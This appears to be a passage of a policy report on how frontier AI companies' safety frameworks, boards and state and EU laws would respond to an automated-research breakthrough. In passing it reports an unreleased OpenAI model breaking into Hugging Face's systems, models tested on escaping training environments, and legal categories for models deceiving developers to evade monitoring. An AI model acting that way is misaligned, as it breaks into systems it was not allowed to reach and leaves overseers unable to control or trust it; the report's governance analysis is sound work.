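Even with a clear lead, Anthropic would have to delay for only a limited time. Suppose it were 12 months ahead and thought that a lead of under three months was no longer significant. If it paused development and its nearest rival kept up a steady pace, the duty to delay would lapse after nine months, whether or not Anthropic had contained the risk. The duty would lapse sooner if the rival also had AI speeding up its research. Anthropic has not said how long a "significant" lead is or what it means by "soon", so its leaders would decide both while their own product was on hold.

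These rules may already apply. On 10 November 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic told US regulators in a filing that it had met its automated research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the filing. The first, on 26 October, warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later Anthropic added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Anthropic based the 10 November statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold.

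Both statements can be true, because the threshold also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen. This means the threshold is met earlier, but outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and METR says redactions prevented it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads also covers models it will "imminently develop", so half of the condition may now be met. The other half is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which would be hard to find two months after OpenAI released Astra. Anthropic says it is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is also considering a policy change to keep people in control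 of frontier development, and that it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic may therefore rewrite the rules for this threshold after crossing it.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, criticised the company in a public statement. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic impulsa IA autoevolutiva ante alertas de riesgos catastróficos*, the coalition accused Anthropic of using safety as an image to attract investors and staff while rushing to build the self-improving AI it warned about. The organisers also criticised Anthropic for abandoning its promise to pause, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The same day, the Future of Life Institute,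 another nonprofit, published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed it and claimed that Anthropic was privately telling potential investors that self-improving AI was its competitive advantage, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

Anthropic's general answer is that companies should be careful together and that the law should require them to be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the danger depends heavily on how companies build AI, including whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and he sets out principles for legislation. This is consistent with the reasons Anthropic gave in February, but it does not address the complaint that Anthropic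 is asking for binding rules after releasing itself from the most binding one it had. The critics would need to explain why a pause by Anthropic alone would make the world safer if OpenAI and others carried on.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI still has a written instruction to stop development in some cases. Its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In all three fields, OpenAI must "halt further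 development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The instruction lapses once OpenAI has specified a standard, which it writes itself and could specify in days if a draft were ready. The separate rule on safeguards during development would still apply, so writing the standard should not be enough on its own to restart training. But OpenAI also decides whether those safeguards are sufficient.

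OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold, but Astra reached one before the update. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the Critical threshold for hacking. No OpenAI model had met any Critical threshold before.

For hacking at the High level, OpenAI requires protection against theft, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement at the same level, it requires only protection against theft. But a model that speeds up AI research does so inside the company, where the rules on release have no effect.

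An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High threshold for hacking vague and notes that AI might greatly help human hackers before it automates their work. It also says OpenAI doesn't make clear how much assurance it would require that its safeguards against misuse work. But the critic considers misuse fairly low-stakes for models that people can only use online, since the company would probably notice small-scale abuse and could withdraw the model. If that is right, many of OpenAI's detailed rules apply where mistakes are easiest to undo.

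### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In August 2026, OpenAI promised to replace this framework, after it became concerned about Astra and after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document because its models were becoming more capable. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". As of early December, the April 2025 version appears to be the latest. A separate document from May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, deals with legal requirements and does not replace the Preparedness Framework.

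OpenAI's practices have changed even though its framework has not. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages (research, internal deployment and release) and says a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. It also wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those used in aviation and nuclear power.

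Reviews at each stage suit a sudden breakthrough better than thresholds do, because they happen even if nobody has noticed anything unusual. The reviewers would still have to understand the model well enough to recognise a danger. Until OpenAI writes the practice into a framework, its leaders can drop it without having to announce a policy change.

### The marginal risk argument

Both companies allow for the possibility that a less careful rival has already made the world more dangerous. They reason that going ahead adds little risk if the rival's model already poses the same danger.

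OpenAI's rule applies if another developer has built or released a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that field, but only if it can "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, and that it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. This summary omits the conditions, but the new rule is much more permissive than the old one.

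Anthropic allows the argument under different conditions. If it considers the industry-wide risk from AI high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, its Risk Report must compare its models and protections with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern Anthropic, must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, however small its share.

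The argument's strength depends on how much the risks overlap. Suppose a rival's model creates a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a company's own model would create the same chance on its own. If the danger comes from terrorists who would use either model, the second model adds almost nothing to the 10%. If the danger is that each model might escape its developer's control, the risks are largely separate, and the total rises to about 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The argument is therefore much stronger for misuse by outsiders than for a breakthrough in automated research, where the main worry is what happens inside the company.

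It also has a flaw when several companies use it. If five firms sell equally dangerous models to the same potential attackers, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, even though withdrawing all five would remove the danger. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's limits the damage, but the comparison would be with whichever developer had the weakest safeguards.

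Both companies would also need to know things that rivals keep secret. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained in November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, putting itself at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. If OpenAI cannot find this out in ordinary times, it would probably struggle to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards were careless, or to confirm that they were careful. That uncertainty keeps OpenAI's own requirements in place under its rule, but removes Anthropic's duty to delay under its appendix.

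### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and expanded it twice in 2025. The September 2025 version has thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, that cover weapons, hacking, large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs, and automated AI research. It takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

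Google's framework has two levels for automated research. A model reaches the lower level when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. It reaches the higher level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. Anthropic allows up to five times the cost, so a system that could do everyone's work at four times the price would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's.

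Google tests for early signs that a model is approaching one of these levels. When it finds them, it draws up a plan for protecting the model from theft and safeguarding its use. Before releasing a model that has reached a level, Google prepares a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate. In September 2025 Google extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced levels for AI research. This extension matters more for a sudden breakthrough than the release rules do, because a company could gain a great deal from such a model without selling it.

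Google says its safeguards will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Its leaders could use this statement to justify either going ahead or asking rivals to slow down. Google has no formal commitment that depends on a particular competitor's behaviour.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta committed to stop development if a model would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" builds the marginal risk argument into the threshold, because a model that is no more useful to criminals than a competitor's model already available to them might not meet it.

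SpaceX's AI unit, formerly the separate company xAI, set numerical limits in its August 2025 framework. For example, its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests about dangerous weapons and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. These limits apply to how a model behaves, so a far more capable model with the same scores would still meet them. The company also said it would temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe.

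### One breakthrough under five frameworks

Suppose a company finds that a new model can do the work of most of its research staff, and believes that a rival is three months behind.

At Anthropic, the model would not be able to replace all researchers and engineers, but leaders would probably conclude that they had met the threshold anyway, since they could expect it to double the rate of progress. They would have to continue the security, monitoring and testing projects, publish an analysis of the new risks, and give an outside reviewer access if they redacted much of it. They would probably have no duty to pause training. One duty to delay applies only if there is clear evidence that no rival will "soon" have such a model, which is hard to reconcile with a three-month lead. The other applies only if there is strong evidence that every close rival is careful. If leaders justified going ahead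 by pointing to the rival, the board and the trust would have to agree.

OpenAI's leaders would rate the model at least High for self-improvement, so they would have to protect it from theft. A model this good at research would very likely also be High for hacking, and OpenAI would then need safeguards against its misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. Whether OpenAI had to halt development would depend on whether it rated the model Critical. A model that can replace most researchers falls short of "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but OpenAI promises extra safeguards for models it merely forecasts will reach Critical. If OpenAI handled the uncertainty as it did with Astra, it would apply the Critical rules and halt development until it had specified a standard. The rival's progress would not justify lowering these requirements, because a company three months behind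 would not yet have built anything that allows OpenAI to do so.

At Google DeepMind, the model would probably reach the lower level for AI research once it had sped up progress, and the company would draw up a response plan. Whether it reached the higher level would depend on whether it could do the work of every team. Under the 2025 frameworks of Meta and SpaceX's AI unit, the ability to do research would not trigger a response by itself. The model would have to help with weapons or hacking, or behave badly enough to exceed a limit.

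Three months later, the rival might reach the same ability with weaker safeguards. If OpenAI could confirm this, it could apply to lower its own requirements to just above the rival's. Anthropic's leaders could give their board a stronger argument that going ahead would add little marginal risk. Either company would then have more freedom to proceed when two developers had such a model instead of one.

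## Who can order a halt or overrule the chief executive?

Under the frameworks, people inside the company make the hardest judgements, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether a rival is close. At all five companies the chief executive, or someone they have chosen, makes these judgements first. To stop a model against the chief executive's wishes, someone would need the power to reverse the decision or to replace the person who made it.

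| Company | Who decides first | Who can overrule them | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | The board, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The board, which the Foundation appoints |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | The board, most of which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects |
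| Google | Executives of Google and its parent, Alphabet | Alphabet's board | Alphabet's board, whose members two founders can effectively choose |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody in practice | Nobody in practice |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Nobody in practice | Nobody in practice |

Among these companies, only OpenAI's board has dismissed its chief executive. It did so in November 2023 and agreed to take him back within five days.

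### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the panel of senior staff that reviews test results, can recommend stopping a model but cannot stop one. The first Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) let executives appoint the group's members and make decisions without the group, so that it could not "filibuster". The 2025 version kept this arrangement.

Under the 2023 rules, the group's chair sent each case to the executives and the board at the same time. Directors could object before the executives acted and could reverse a decision afterwards. The Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors, now does this review. Since October 2025 it has belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The Foundation held about 26% of the shares after that year's restructuring, but it appoints and can remove the business's directors.

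Under a condition Delaware's attorney general set for OpenAI's restructuring, the committee can demand safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. None of the other four companies has published a veto as strong. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board. He is not a member of the business's board but may observe its meetings.

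The condition explicitly mentions release, but a model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous without ever leaving the company. The committee would have to argue that its general power to demand safeguards also covers training and internal use. It would also need the Foundation's support in a serious dispute. When the arrangement began, every Foundation director except Kolter, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the board of the business. If they backed the committee, they would be overruling decisions they had overseen as directors of the business.

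### Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer's duties include approving these decisions, which implies a power to refuse, but Anthropic's policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over the role in 2024. A founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but he also owns a large stake in the company whose models he judges.

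The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. Both bodies must approve it themselves if the marginal risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This gives the trust something close to a veto when Anthropic's leaders would be most tempted to justify going ahead by citing a rival. But the executives who approve the report also judge how much the argument mattered, and they could avoid a vote by relying on the model's safeguards instead. Because the requirement applies to the periodic report, staff could also be using a model long before either body votes.

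The trust can ask for an outside review of any Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. A reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and then has 30 days to comment. Criticism could therefore arrive up to 37 days after the board gets the report, which is slow for a decision about a training run, even if it is quick for an audit.

The trust's main power is over the board. The trust has five trustees, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to insulate them from financial interest in the company. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. It can now elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's authorised seats. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss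 the chief executive directly. Trustees who wanted a halt would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with people who agreed. They could replace directors quickly only if they already had candidates in mind.

Anthropic's seven founders hold, through Founder LLC, a single share with 50.1% of the voting power on general matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If they decide by simple majority, four founders can outvote all other shareholders combined. They cannot use this share to elect the trust's directors.

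*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online critique from before the listing, points out that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule survives and the founders' share counts in such a vote, outside investors could not make such changes alone, because they have only 49.9% of the votes. The founders could make them with support from other stockholders. If the threshold were two-thirds, they would need about a third of the other votes.

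Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not give this committee its own power to halt a model, which OpenAI's equivalent committee has.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of the shareholder votes. DeepMind's internal councils review safety, but their members work for the company. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had rejected DeepMind's request for more independence through a separate legal structure, after years of negotiation.

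Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board and controls about three-fifths of shareholder votes, so he could replace any director who opposed him. Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, xAI. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by 2024, before it became part of SpaceX.

Founder control can help safety because Zuckerberg or Musk could stop a training run the same day without fear that investors would dismiss them. But nobody inside the company could make either of them stop if he wanted to continue.

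### What directors can weigh, and who can sue them

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors ultimately owe their loyalty to the stockholders, although courts rarely second-guess their business decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's for-profit arm. Their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware law protects directors' decisions about that balance if they are informed, have no personal interest in the outcome, and reach a result that a person of sound judgement could approve.

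This gives directors legal room to halt a profitable model. It also lets them continue, because a reasonable person could think that staying ahead of careless rivals benefits the public. Anthropic told investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, which should make it harder for investors to complain if it does.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. They need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply and a fairly small investor could bring a case. People whom a model might harm can't sue to enforce the requirement, although they could sue over actual injuries.

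Another, stricter condition from the attorney general requires that, on questions of safety and security, directors of OpenAI's business consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A public official can also hold OpenAI to its commitments, so enforcement doesn't depend on investors.

Nobody has tested the balancing rule on a decision of this size. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars.

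### Who declares that OpenAI has reached AGI

Under the AGI clause, OpenAI's nonprofit board could originally decide when the company had reached AGI. The directors could have declared AGI to keep a breakthrough from Microsoft, the company's largest partner, without dismissing anyone.

The companies had already weakened this power before they dropped the clause. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced the expert panel along with terms that let it keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030, according to terms quoted by Willison.

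Since April 2026 Microsoft's licence has been non-exclusive, and its payments from OpenAI no longer depend on what the technology can do, so OpenAI's leaders can call a system AGI without changing Microsoft's rights or payments. The published summary of these terms does not mention an expert panel, and no outside body has a published role in confirming that a system is AGI. Directors who wanted to restrict a breakthrough would now have to rely on their powers over safety and over the chief executive.

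### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had unusual freedom because a nonprofit controlled the business, no investor had a seat on the board, and the directors' duty was to the mission. The six directors were Altman; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and on Sunday night replaced her with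 Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

Hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. They said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. They also claimed that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

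Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Altman gave up his board seat, which he regained the following March, and accepted an outside investigation.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. They had to back down because the staff could leave together for Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and could have rebuilt much of the company outside the nonprofit's control. Holding out might have destroyed OpenAI without stopping the work. The directors also gave employees no specific reason to support them.

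The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. According to the summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

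In a podcast interview that May, by contrast, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Taylor responded by citing the investigation's findings.

Part of the dispute concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that approved either company's release of models above a certain level of ability. OpenAI (2023) had described it to the UK government three weeks before the dismissal. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. In 2025 Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal that Altman had told directors that the safety board had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved only one. She also reported that Altman had told Murati that the legal department had exempted a later model from review, and that the company's top lawyer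 did not confirm this. If these accounts are right, the directors could not rely on what they heard about safety reviews, even though no dangerous breakthrough was involved.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo to the outside directors accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of his evidence came from Murati, and he had not checked it with others involved. He called the board inexperienced and its process rushed. He also described talks that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was under oath, but he had changed sides during the crisis and later founded a competing company.

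The episode is better evidence about dismissing a popular chief executive than about halting a model. Directors who asked for a two-week pause and could show staff an alarming test result might get much more support.

### The rumour of a secret breakthrough

On 22 November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board before Altman's dismissal to warn of a powerful discovery. Reuters, which had not seen the letter, linked the warning to a project called Q*, which some staff thought might be a step towards AGI. Its sources said the system could solve mathematics problems at a schoolchild's level, which mattered mainly as a sign that the method might scale.

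The Verge, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. Altman later called the earlier report an "unfortunate leak", which suggests that a project of that name existed. In 2024, Reuters linked the project to OpenAI's work on models that reason step by step. There is no public evidence that OpenAI had anything close to AGI in 2023, and Sutskever's memo was about Altman's honesty and management.

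### What boards would hear in time

Directors can use their powers only if they know what is happening, and most of what they know comes from the executives they oversee. OpenAI's 2023 framework provided for a monthly report to the board. Anthropic updates its board every quarter on staff reports of possible violations of its safety policy, and promises to notify the board promptly if it substantiates a report that involves a serious safety risk. Staff can send reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a director.

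Much more progress would happen in each of these intervals if AI were speeding up research. At Anthropic's threshold, a quarter would bring six months of ordinary progress, and at the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold, a month would bring five months' worth. Anthropic warned investors that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Directors depend on those evaluations, so they would be even further behind.

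AI may also change what chief executives tell their boards. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chief executive finds a possible deal and tries to judge whether it is worth doing. If she cannot, she can ask the board. Its advice is good, but asking suggests that she lacks ability and makes her dismissal more likely. Shareholders in the model therefore do best with a board that is somewhat friendly to her, because she would not consult a very strict one.

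AI gives a chief executive an alternative to consulting her board. Suppose she has a problem she cannot solve, with an expected value of 0 if she gets no help and 0.9 if she consults the board. If an AI adviser can solve 60% of such problems, she can expect 0.6 without telling anyone. Consulting the board then adds only 0.3, but the risk to her job from asking is as high as before. The model predicts that shareholders will respond by choosing a friendlier board, which monitors her less and keeps her in post longer, and that chief executives will be paid less. Giving directors AI only partly offsets these effects, unless it improves their abilities more than hers.

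Ferreira and Li offer a theory about companies in general, without data on AI developers. But their conditions for reversing the effect look especially hard to meet at a frontier developer, where the chief executive can use unreleased models that outside directors may not have access to. The result also depends on the executive consulting AI in private. That consultation would be less private if the company gave directors records of how executives used its models on major safety decisions, though executives might then consult the models less openly.

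In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly over whether AI should make decisions or only advise on them. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, publicly supported keeping people in charge. Amodei told Newsweek that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and distinguished AI governing society from AI carrying out a task such as driving. Safety decisions inside a company fall somewhere between the two. If a model writes the code, runs the tests and summarises the results, directors may formally approve a decision that the model has largely shaped.

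### Faster ways to stop

Some procedures are meant to work before a board can meet. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a fast track for urgent risks and recommended safety drills at least once a year. Its current incident response plan covers detection, investigation and containment. Neither this plan, as OpenAI describes it, nor Anthropic's policy explicitly gives ordinary technical staff the right to stop a training run.

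*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that any technical employee of a government-run project who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run through one designated contact. The contact would have no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the employee might have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final decision. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to present a safety case.

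Other industries already let junior staff stop work. Toyota's production workers can pull a cord that halts the line when they see a problem, and many construction companies let employees stop work they consider dangerous. The US government has a similar system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, the system cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

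Short pauses should cause little delay. If restarting were quick, 20 false alarms of an hour each would take up less than 1% of a 90-day training run. Sabotage is a greater worry, since an employee could repeatedly halt a run under the pretence of safety. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests limiting this by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour, or by letting staff request a pause but not order one, which would be slower.

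A company could adopt the proposal's emergency halt without waiting for the government. The proposed board would be harder to copy, because it relies on Congress to give directors binding authority and on a single project with no domestic rivals. A supermajority of the board would also have to approve each move to a riskier stage, such as internal deployment, so a divided board would keep the model from moving forward. At today's companies, executives can usually proceed unless someone stops them.

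## What must the company tell governments, and what can they make it do?

A government might be able to stop executives whom nobody inside the company can stop, but it would first have to find out about the breakthrough. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that require frontier developers to report some dangers, while the US federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements. Under the three state laws, a company that made a breakthrough would probably have nothing urgent to report until something went wrong. Yet in June 2026, a federal order led Anthropic to withdraw a model from all its customers in less than five hours.

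### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house.

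A company that breaks its own framework therefore breaks the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group. But the law probably covers only the promises in the framework a company publishes to comply with it. OpenAI keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so its instruction to halt development at the Critical level may not be enforceable. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and they have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and their reasons. Leaders could relax a rule and act on the change for a month before the public found out.

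Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
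- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

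California's list of reportable incidents does not include a jump in a model's ability, although legislators wrote that incident reports would help the government respond when dangerous new capabilities emerge. If a model became able to replace the whole research staff overnight, the company would not have to report it as an incident. Even the theft of the model's weights would be reportable only if someone was harmed.

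There are practical reasons not to require companies to report sudden jumps in capability. A reporting duty needs a trigger that both a company and a court can recognise, and companies have struggled to define a jump even for their own use. If the state asked for every surprising test score, it might receive many false alarms and have few staff able to interpret them. The drawback of leaving jumps out is that officials learn of a danger only after it has caused harm or a model has been caught deceiving its developer. Requiring companies to report when a model crosses one of their own thresholds would avoid most of the definition problem, but it would give them a reason to set those thresholds high.

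The state could still learn of a jump more slowly, through the summaries that large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The law that requires them expressly lets the state pass incident reports and staff complaints to the federal government, but it does not mention the summaries.

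The public would usually find out even later. A company must publish a report on a new model's risks by the time it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Internal use does not count as deployment, and neither does giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model.

The definition of a frontier model leaves another gap because it depends on computing power. If a new training method produced a breakthrough with fewer than 10^26 operations, most of these duties would not apply to the model. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

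### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendments replaced much of the original text with language similar to California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). A jump in capability without an accident is therefore very unlikely to be reportable in New York either, although the state's regulator may add reporting requirements.

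New York gives companies much less time than California to report an incident. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul wrote that they must report within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A company that takes a week to decide whether an event qualifies would therefore still have 72 hours after that. The report must also state whether the incident was associated with internal use, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

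Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors modelled it on the California and New York laws, so a jump in capability alone probably isn't an incident under the Illinois law. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency agency a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*.

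Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring yearly independent audits, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls a first in the US. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own rules after a breakthrough, but perhaps not until many months later. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects the first audits in 2028.

The EU requires earlier notice, based on training computation rather than a jump in capability. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 computing operations in training, a tenth of California's figure. The Commission could therefore know that a large model exists before the company knows what the model can do.

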